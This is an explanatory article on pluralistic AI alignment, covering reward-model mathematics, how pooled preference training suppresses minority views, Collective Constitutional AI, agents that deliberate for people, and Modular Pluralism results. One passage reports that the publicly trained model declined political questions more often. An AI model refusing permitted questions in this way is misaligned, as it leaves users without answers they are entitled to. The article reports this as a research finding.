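# Modular and participatory AI alignment that keeps several modes of response

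## Averaged policies, response modes and communities

AI alignment is the work of making a model's behaviour fit human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the branch that deals with disagreement among the people a language model serves. Developers usually pool many people's judgments and train one model on them. Researchers have proposed several designs that keep the judgments apart instead: a separate model for each community, several scoring functions, a single model that answers differently for different groups, or rules that a community writes for itself. Most of these designs change part of one standard training method.

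### Training on human comparisons

Developers start by training a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three further steps that turn it into an assistant. First, developers train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns the question-and-answer format. Second, people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to those choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the first model with a small addition, and it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the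 language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model rests on an assumption from the statistics of paired comparison, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any score difference into a number between 0 and 1, and equal scores give one half. Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one) over all comparisons.

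Suppose that 70 out of 100 comparisons favour A and 30 favour B. The reward model's best-fitting score gap between A and B is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether every person leans mildly towards A and picks it seven times in ten, or 70 people always choose A and 30 always choose B. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish a mild shared preference from a split with a firm minority.

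The last step adjusts the policy. In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability; for a language model the actions are answers, so the policy π(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x. Developers look for the policy that maximises

(average reward) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the model before this step, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small β lets it move further away to raise the score. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and optimising without a penalty produces answers that score well but aren't good.

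An averaged policy is a single policy trained on everyone's preferences together, with no record of who held which. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this approach. About 40 contractors did the labelling, and OpenAI trained the reward model on their rankings of responses to some 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the data rarely showed where the contractors disagreed. The OpenAI team acknowledged this and wrote that the average labeller's preference may be the wrong target, for instance where a text disproportionately affects a minority group. They suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

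Comparison training is now one of several stages. Lambert lists it with instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. He associates comparison training with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Questions on which people reasonably disagree have no checkable answers, so the newer reinforcement learning offers little guidance on them.

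Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that fitting the average preference treats human variation as noise when it is information. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the objection more sharply in their position paper, *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, arguing that a model that maximises average preference may be well aligned to nobody in particular. They accept comparison training for ordinary requests but object to it where legitimate stakeholders want different things.

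### Response modes and communities

A response mode is a distinct approach to answering a prompt, one that some group of people would endorse. For example, a user may have to choose between a promotion abroad and staying near elderly parents. An answer could give priority to the user's own ambitions, start from duty to family, or explore an arrangement among siblings. These are three different modes, but rewording the duty answer does not create another.

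The groups that endorse such modes are communities in a loose sense. A community may be a demographic group, such as people over 65, or a country. Surveys cover both, so researchers can check a model against real answers, but belonging to such a group explains little about why any one member holds a view, and members often disagree. A community may also be an online forum, whose members share norms partly because they chose to join, or a professional role, such as nurse or hospital administrator. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of the field, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against treating a role as another demographic category, since it may reflect the duties of a job rather than a person's settled preferences.

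A community can also be a cluster found in data, where an algorithm groups people who judge alike, whatever their age or nationality. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a 2025 University of Washington dissertation, reports that such clusters predicted people's judgments far better than demographic groupings of the same size, which is a good reason not to use demographic groups by default. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that a component that predicts comparisons well need not correspond to any stable community, and they want people to validate any value label that researchers attach to a component. A cluster also cannot hold a meeting or send a delegate, because people do not know which cluster they belong to.

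### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, and most later work uses their terms.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. For a prompt x, the window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, where an answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A model is Overton-pluralistic if its response sets out the whole window. Steerable pluralism concerns requests that come with a stated perspective, group or value, a; the model is steerably pluralistic if its answer is consistent with a or follows from it. Distributional pluralism compares frequencies. The model should give each answer about as often as a reference population G does:

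P_model(y | x) ≈ P_G(y | x).

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate averaged policies, response modes and communities with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their invented figures, 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

Under Overton pluralism, the correct behaviour is a single answer that lays out the three positions. It should include every position with real support, regardless of its share, and leave out unsupported ones.

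Suppose the user now asks the model to give priority to access for people with limited mobility. Under steerable pluralism, the model should reason from that priority and stick to it, perhaps concluding with exemptions for adapted vehicles and for drop-offs at clinics. A balanced overview of the three camps would fail here because the user asked for an answer based on that priority.

Distributional pluralism can be judged only over many answers. If a hundred people put the bare question to the model, about fifty of the answers should favour broad expansion, thirty should favour exemptions and twenty should favour the present rules. Each answer may be quite one-sided. A model that gave the balanced overview all hundred times would meet the Overton standard but fail the distributional one, since no resident in the example answered that way. Sorensen and colleagues accept that these two standards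 can conflict and that a single model may be unable to meet all three.

They also list the problems each kind leaves open. Presenting the range of reasonable answers requires somebody to decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly chosen range produces false balance. Steering requires a list of permitted perspectives, and broad labels encourage stereotypes. Frequency matching reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and it is unclear whose frequencies a general-purpose assistant should match.

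Researchers disagree about whether personalisation, the fitting of a model to one user, is a form of steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as one. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring field, arguing that predicting one person's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement in a population. Their distinction is more useful for judging whether a system preserves a minority's views.

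### Modular and participatory

Discussions of these designs often conflate modularity with participation. A design is modular if developers can add or replace one part without rebuilding the rest. It is participatory if the people it represents contribute something to it or decide something about it.

Modular Pluralism, a 2024 design in which a general model merges the outputs of several community models, is modular but need not be participatory, because a developer can train a community model on existing texts without speaking to the community's members. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public contributed to the written principles, but the developers then trained one shared model on them, so the method is participatory without being modular. A model can also keep several response modes without modules. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*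 (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) describes a single small model trained to set out a range of views by itself.

Participation also comes in degrees. InstructGPT's contractors supplied the comparisons, but OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The contractors stood in for future users, whom nobody consulted. A design can let people supply data without letting them decide how developers use it.

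### Retention and the reference population

Retention is how far a minority's view remains in a model's answers. It has three tests, which correspond to the three kinds of pluralism. The view is present if ordinary answers to the question include it. It is available if a user who asks for it gets a faithful version. It is proportionate if its frequency in the model's answers matches the minority's measured share. For example, a model might include the position of the 20% who want to keep current access to the city's streets in every overview, but still produce a caricature when a user asks for their best case.

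The third test needs a measure of how far apart two sets of frequencies are. Total variation distance is the simpler of the two common ones:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

In words, it is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = ½(P + Q):

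JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / M(y) ).

The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is the Jensen–Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, both range from 0 to 1. The divergence stays finite even when one side never gives an answer that the other does, because it compares each side with the average of the two distributions, which includes every answer either side gives.

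Sorensen and colleagues report a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.26 between Japanese and American respondents on a set of international survey questions. The distance between the American respondents and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a long-superseded Meta model, was 0.37 before alignment training and 0.53 after it.

A model's predictions can be a small distance from a group's answers and still omit a minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model has dropped the third answer entirely. The Jensen–Shannon distance for the same pair is 0.24, so the two measures are not interchangeable, and neither shows which answer is missing.

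The choice of population matters as much as the choice of measure. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's invented cases, a population consists of two equal groups, and an option is favoured by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. A model reverses these figures. It still correctly predicts an even split over the whole population, so the total variation distance there is zero, but within each group the distance is 0.6. Whether the model reflects public opinion therefore depends on which population is meant, and a claim of retention can't be checked unless it names a reference population.

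Wu and Bodhwani pair each objective with the people whose judgments define success. They found 29 studies that specified both, and some fall into more than one cell of the resulting grid.

| Kind of pluralism | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

A single coder made the counts using strict entry rules, so an empty cell does not prove that nobody has tried. The top row is still striking because, under those rules, no study checked an overview of reasonable views against the views that a particular country or subgroup itself considers reasonable.

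### Where the positions divide

Defenders of one shared policy can point out that a system must often act, and that a single action can't represent several positions as an essay can. They can add that long answers from ordinary assistants already tend to mention several views. Advocates of community models and of multiple reward functions reply that a preference lost in pooling is hard to recover, so preferences have to be separated before pooling. Others expect one capable model, properly steered, to achieve the same result with fewer components. Another group cares more about who has authority than about architecture, and wants communities to supply the behaviour and govern it.

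These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether minority values are still reflected in the answers people actually receive. The second is whether a model built or steered to represent a group resembles its members or only an outsider's idea of them. The third is who decides how far a community's own version of model behaviour may differ from everyone else's.

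## One shared policy, and what pooling does to minority preferences

### The case for a single policy

A single policy gives everyone who sends the same prompt the same chance of each answer. If a landlord and a tenant ask about the same eviction, the same policy answers both, so neither has to wonder whether the other got a version tailored to their side. Systems that answer differently by group give up this form of equal treatment, which matters most when two users have opposing interests in a dispute.

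A shared policy also doesn't require knowing who the user is. A system that behaves differently for different groups has to learn or guess which group a user belongs to, by collecting personal data or inferring it from how the user writes. If it guesses wrong, it applies another group's values. Even without such errors, it poorly serves people who belong to several groups or to none on the developer's list.

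A single written policy also makes accountability easier, because journalists, regulators and users can all read it and object to the same sentence. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate written principles far more easily than the opaque choices of paid labellers. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats alignment as a matter of governance, in which people must ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and affected communities need ways to contest the answer. Twenty community versions of a policy would need twenty such processes instead of one. LaCroix is not defending uniformity, however, since on the same account a transparent system with a perfectly specified objective is still misaligned if it serves some people at the expense of others.

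Defenders of a shared policy can answer that people who disagree about values may still accept rules that come from a fair procedure. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that alignment should look for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of the one true moral theory. Collective Constitutional AI is the best-known attempt to put that idea into practice.

### Collective Constitutional AI

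Constitutional AI is a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model picks which of two responses better fits a written principle, and these choices replace human judgments about harm. Training for helpfulness still uses human comparisons. The list of principles is called the constitution, and Anthropic's staff wrote or selected the original one. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) kept the training method but asked members of the public for the principles.

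A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which it could not track. The team admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted junk submissions. At the time, about 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter excluded a large part of the public that such systems may also affect.

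Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything the researchers judged irrelevant, leaving 275 statements. The statements removed as irrelevant included some real demands that changing the constitution could not have met, such as that the AI should report illegal activity.

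**Opinion groups.** An algorithm placed each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and a second algorithm divided the map into clusters of people who voted alike. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, which does not match the 1,002 participants reported elsewhere in the paper.)

**Group-aware consensus.** The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

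GAC(s) = P(agree | larger group, s) × P(agree | smaller group, s).

If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 76% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The statements that entered the constitution scored at least 0.723. Since neither group's agreement rate can exceed 1, each statement needed at least 72.3% agreement in both groups, so the smaller group could block any statement it disliked.

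This protects minority groups much better than a simple majority vote does, but only if the clustering detects them. If a community makes up a tenth of each cluster and unanimously rejects a statement that everybody else accepts, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority", which understates the smaller cluster's veto but is fair from the standpoint of such a community.

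The team chose the cut-off to make the public's document comparable with Anthropic's constitution, not for a democratic reason. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that...", which produced 75 principles.

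One seed statement was that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights. Another was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. The opinion groups divided over these statements, both fell below the cut-off, and the researchers dropped them. The public constitution therefore has no principle on how to rank the two, and a model trained on it has to settle the question from its other training. The researchers had considered instead keeping every statement and weighting each by its votes, which would have left the disagreement in the training signal.

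The team trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public model used the public's principles, and the Standard model used Anthropic's. Both were the size of Claude Instant 1.2, an Anthropic model from 2023. They scored almost the same on a broad knowledge test (72.3% public, 72.4% Standard) and on school mathematics (85.6% public, 85.2% Standard), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of an established test, with a comparatively large improvement for disability, which the public's principles mention and Anthropic's do not.

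Using the public's rules did not bring the model's answers closer to the public's opinions. On a test that compares a model's answers with Americans' survey responses, the public model scored two to three points lower than the Standard model for every political group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to refusals. Participants had asked for impartiality, and the public model more often declined to give an opinion on political questions.

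The researchers also did not directly measure how well the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and test such principles, noted the same gap. The researchers left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model.

The team reads the votes as evidence of common ground. Its polarisation index for a statement is 1 minus the absolute difference between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, so an even split gives 1 and unanimity gives 0. The median was 0.25. But most of the statements were very general. Few people would vote against an AI that is honest, respectful or kind, and the team accepts that people who agree on a principle may disagree about how to apply it. Asking people for abstract rules and keeping the popular ones will tend to show agreement.

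### Agents that deliberate for individuals

Most people will never take the time to vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether software could take part for them. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, had a language-model agent interview a person about a policy question and then argue that person's position in a written discussion with other agents. Another agent, called the Policy Writer, drafted a policy and revised it during the discussion. The process still produces one shared policy, but each person has an agent representing them in the discussion.

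The team's early trials illustrate the trouble with abstract rules. Agents representing simulated people held 1,000 discussions on how to govern swarms of AI agents, and they agreed so readily on a written statement that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers then had agents divide a fund among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another, and real differences appeared in the outcomes.

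The main experiment used budgets. Its 746 participants were recruited to resemble the American population. Each person went through three processes in random order, on different AI safety topics. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, their own agent spoke for them. In the third, the baseline, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

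Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Direct participation and representation by an agent did not differ significantly on fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure. The 68% matches a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, where agents gained 0.26 standard deviations over the single AI and direct discussion gained 0.38. The same calculation gives about 58% for the 1-to-10 ratings and 40% for ratings taken during the process. In the "direct" discussions, each participant deliberated with four machines and no other people. When asked to compare agents with an all-human discussion, participants were evenly split.

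Participants also changed their own budgets less after sending an agent to the discussion, moving 13.9 percentage points compared with 15.4 after taking part directly. The difference is small, but it is a loss because deliberation is partly meant to let people change their minds after hearing others.

The study's more worrying finding is that some agents had more influence than others. In 5,947 further discussions with simulated people, the researchers varied each agent's instructions and measured how close the final budget came to the wishes of the person it represented (100 minus the total variation distance, in percentage points). Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages, up to about 100 words, than when told to be brief. They also had more influence when told to be less cooperative. Stating the person's preferred numbers helped, but exaggerating them helped less than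 stating them plainly. Speaking later in the round also helped. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents on any of the four rival models, and those on Mistral Large had less. Telling agents to argue by logic or by personal story made no significant difference.

These effects come from simulated people and may be larger or smaller with real people. They still show how a process with one agent per person can give more say to people who know how to instruct an agent or can afford a better one. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

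The interview is probably essential to the design. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes agents built without interviews, from the survey records of people in a 2017 South Korean poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. A panel in that poll answered the same questions before and after deliberating. The agents reproduced neither the panel's opening opinions nor how those opinions changed.

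### What pooled comparisons do to a minority

Part of a model's training uses public principles, and much of the rest uses human comparisons. The objection to a shared policy is clearest for the comparisons, because a short calculation shows how pooling them affects minority preferences.

Let 70% of people choose answer A over answer B nine times in ten, and let the other 30% choose B nine times in ten. With everyone's comparisons in one pool, A wins

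0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

of the time. The Bradley–Terry score gap that fits this best is ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66 (the resemblance between the two numbers is a coincidence). A reward model trained only on the majority would have a gap of ln 9, about 2.2, in favour of A, and one trained only on the minority would have the same gap in favour of B. The pooled gap of 0.66 describes neither camp.

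The next step is to train the policy, which maximises average reward minus β times its distance from the starting policy. This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is fixed and the second is never positive, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. For two answers, the odds of A against B are therefore the starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/β).

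If the model starts out evenly divided between A and B, the share of answers that give B is 1/(1 + e^(gap/β)):

| Penalty strength β | Share of answers giving B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 6.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.13% |

At β = 0.1, a view that nearly a third of people firmly hold appears in about one answer in 760. The optimiser put almost all the probability on the other side because that side scored modestly higher and the penalty was weak, not because anyone decided to suppress the minority view.

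At β = 1 the policy reproduces the pooled comparisons exactly, so it gives B 34% of the time. That is close to the minority's 30% share, but only by coincidence, since 27 of the 34 points come from the minority and seven from the majority's occasional choice of B. The match also depends on the model starting from an even split. If it had begun by giving B only 10% of the time, B would fall to about 5% even at β = 1.

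Unlike this example, real training stops before it reaches the optimum, and real answers differ in many respects at once. The calculation also covers only one test of retention, whether a view keeps its share of the answers. The model may still do well when a user asks outright for the best case for B, because that is a different prompt. Still, the example shows that pooling combined with a weak penalty amplifies a majority far beyond its size, and that a developer who looks only at the average reward will not notice. This problem motivates designs with several reward functions, such as maximin training, which raises the reward of the worst-served group.

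### Pooling is not majority rule

Pooled training follows the majority when there are two answers, but with three or more it can pass over the answer that most people rank first.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. Add up, for each answer, the share of people who prefer it to each rival:

- A beats B with 0.6 and beats C with 0.6, for a total of 1.2.
- B beats A with 0.4 and beats C with 1.0, for a total of 1.4.
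- C beats A with 0.4 and beats B with 0, for a total of 0.4.

B has the highest total, although 60% of people like A best and would give it the win in a head-to-head vote against either rival. B wins because nobody ranks it last. These totals are called Borda scores.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when there is hidden context, standard reward training scores answer A above answer B if and only if A has the higher Borda score. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects people's choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as who made the comparison.

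The reason lies in how the scores fit the data. A reward model has a single number for each answer, so it cannot match every pairwise result when people disagree. At the best fit it matches totals instead:

Σ_b σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b).

The right-hand side is the answer's Borda score. The left-hand side is the total number of wins that the fitted scores predict, and it grows as r(a) grows, so more wins overall mean a higher score. In the three-answer example, everyone prefers B to C, which would push their scores infinitely far apart, so the theorem includes a small penalty on large scores. It also assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and comparisons drawn evenly from all possible pairs. In practice, labellers see only a few answers that a model produced. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also cautions that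 an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast space of possible answers and changes as developers collect more data. The voting rule is therefore best treated as a guide to the direction in which training pushes the model.

Even so, several familiar weaknesses of Borda voting carry over. The outcome depends on which other answers are included. In the example, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4 if C is left out, so developers can change the winner by including an answer that nobody ranks first. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8, C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2.

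Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school-leavers on university admission. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income homes. Suppose that 80% of users are well off, and that the information causes each of them one unit of annoyance but brings each poorer user ten units of benefit. Including it produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user, but users reject it in 80% of comparisons, so training removes it. More comparisons would not help, because they would still omit the strength of people's preferences. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do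 not conclude that the strongest should win.

Their experiment on real data is only indirect evidence about communities, because the conflicting preferences came from the instructions given to labellers. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on this data and tested them on prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time. Training on both sets together, with no record of which was which, raised this to 25.1%, so pooling lost much of what the harmlessness labellers were asked to protect.

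A developer can detect the problem without knowing who the labellers were. The researchers propose a reward model that instead estimates a spread of possible scores for each answer. A wide spread suggests that people judged the answer by different standards. In one version of the method, hidden context accounted for 11% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 23% in the harmlessness data, but 47% in the two combined. Ranking answers by the low end of the spread penalizes those that some labellers strongly reject. In another version, this cut the rate of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on ordinary requests. The method keeps one shared policy and does not sort people into groups. It avoids answers that some people find unacceptable, but it does not supply the answers they would have preferred.

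### How alike models' answers are

If training narrows answers in this way, the effect might be visible in deployed models. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for it in responses to open-ended queries, which have no single right answer. They collected about 26,000 such queries from real chatbot conversations, put 100 of them to more than 70 language models 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared answers using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point the same way.

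In 79% of model-query pairs, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Combining several models may therefore add little variety if their training overlaps.

Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each of several hundred responses and pairs of responses. Reward models' scores agreed less well with the average human rating both when people disagreed with one another and when they thought the responses were about equally good. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when ratings cover a narrower range. But the drop is still consistent with reward models imposing a ranking where people share none.

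In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) seriously challenge the main finding. They point out that two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a length and a tone, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. The original study compared its results only with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which have a similarity of around 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of pairs exceeding 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is still two to three times the new baseline, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared. Nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers to the same prompts, so it is unknown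 whether people would vary more.

In the best-known example, one answer dominates but minority answers still appear. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors for time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 750 new answers from 15 models, including several released in 2026, and found a river in 80.5% of them. They also found many rarer images, mostly in answers that offered several metaphors. Of the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used the river.

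None of this shows that pooled preferences cause the sameness. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the original training text, from alignment training or from models learning from one another's output. Metaphors and mottos are also very different from disputed values. The study supports the narrower point that asking one model many times, or asking many models, is an unreliable way to get different answers.

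### Telling a shared policy to present several views

Defenders of a single policy can reply to the arithmetic by proposing that the model be told to present more than one view. The public constitution already contains such instructions. One principle favours balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation, and another is "Choose the response that most acknowledges more than one correct answer." Such an instruction applies to everybody, requires no sorting, and can put a minority's position in every answer instead of one in 760.

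Simple instructions have some effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, such as asking the model to avoid clichés or what most models would write. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the models spread their answers more evenly across ideas they already produced. The researchers did not test the quality of the answers.

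An explicit rule is necessary because pooled comparisons may not produce balanced answers on their own. If the 70% who favour A and the 30% who favour B all rank a balanced overview second, behind their own side's answer, A's Borda score is 1.4, the overview's is 1.0 and B's is 0.6. The overview loses as long as one camp is a majority and its members like their own answer best. A written principle can override that result, since the judging model then compares the answers for balance rather than popularity. Developers can also train a model directly to cover a range of views.

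Such a rule can misfire. Training the public model towards impartiality led it to decline political questions more often, and when it declines, it presents no one's view. The principles on balance also do not list the sides, so the model has to supply them from its training. It can therefore leave out a position that is rare or distorted in its training data, even when the overview is supposed to include it.

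## A separate language model for each community

Developers can supply views that a general model lacks by training a small language model on a community's own texts and passing the small model's output to the general model. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known system of this kind, and several later designs reuse its structure.

### The case for separate models

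Retraining a model on the preferences of particular groups requires access to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many of the most widely used assistants are closed, meaning their owners sell answers but keep the weights private, so nobody outside the company can retrain them. Proponents of community models point out that a community model is separate from the general model and passes it text, so it works with closed models as well as open ones.

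The second argument is that separate models make gaps easier to fix after release. Suppose a developer learns that its assistant handles questions about West African family customs badly. Retraining a large model is expensive, but the developer can train one more small model on suitable texts and add it to the pool without changing the general model or the other community models.

With separate models, a minority's preferred answer also doesn't have to outscore the majority's, as it does in a shared reward model. Each community model learns only from its own community's texts, so that community's view is at least written out in full before anything is merged.

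Wu and Bodhwani agree that separate components are easier to inspect, because a developer can read each comment before the general model merges it. But they point out that this design moves the coverage problem to an earlier stage, since no later step can recover a community's perspective if nobody has built a model for it.

### How Modular Pluralism works

The team trained six versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters, to predict the next word. They trained three on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning Reddit discussions. They used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones.

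When a user asks a question q, each community model cᵢ writes a comment:

mᵢ = cᵢ(q), for i = 1, …, k.

The general model then uses the comments in one of three ways, one for each kind of pluralism.

For Overton pluralism, the general model reads the question together with all the comments and summarises them into one answer:

answer = LLM(q | m₁, …, m_k).

For steerable pluralism, the user names an attribute a, such as a value or a political party. The general model picks the comment that best reflects this attribute and writes its answer from that comment:

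m* = select(m₁, …, m_k | q, a), then answer = LLM(q | m*, a).

The general model can choose only from the comments in the pool. If a user asks for a Buddhist view, it has to pick the closest of the six political comments and supply the Buddhist ideas itself.

For distributional pluralism, the general model reads one comment at a time. After each, it gives a probability for every possible answer to the question, and the system takes a weighted sum:

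dᵢ = LLM(q | mᵢ), then d = Σ wᵢ dᵢ, where the weights wᵢ add up to 1.

The probabilities in dᵢ come from the general model after it has read the comment, not from the community model. This third method therefore works with a closed model only if the provider discloses those probabilities.

*Modular Pluralism* estimates that running six community models adds about 10% more computation if the general model has 405 billion parameters, since six models of seven billion parameters add 42 billion. For steerable answers, it estimates only 1.7% more, on the grounds that one community model is enough. But the selection step it describes compares comments from the whole pool, so all six models have to run first. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* cites the added complexity and delay as a reason to train a single small model instead. VISPA, another later method, also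 works by steering one model.

### What the 2024 tests found

The team tested the system on six tasks. Two measured Overton pluralism with Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that pairs situations, such as taking down the web forum 4chan, with the values at stake, such as free speech. In one, a language inference model, which detects whether one sentence follows from another, counted how many of the listed values appeared in each answer. In the other, five people and, separately, GPT-4 chose which of two answers was more pluralistic.

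Two tasks measured steering. In the first, the model had to classify whether a given value supports an action, opposes it, or could do either. In the second, it had to predict the most common answer a particular American group gave to a survey question.

The last two tasks compared probabilities, one using surveys from many countries and the other using moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, the model should be certain in clear cases and evenly split in contested ones.

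The researchers compared Modular Pluralism with three alternatives. The first was the plain general model. The second was the same model with an added instruction to reflect diverse values and perspectives. The third sent each question to the single most suitable community model and gave the general model only that comment. These are the results for ChatGPT, in the GPT-3.5 version of the time:

| Task | Plain model | Instructed to be diverse | One community model | Modular Pluralism |
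|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed values that appear in the answer | 24.7% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 54.9% |
| Correct judgments of whether a value supports an action | 60.0% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct predictions of a group's most common survey answer | 53.1% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 56.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon distance from countries' survey answers (lower is better) | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.316 |

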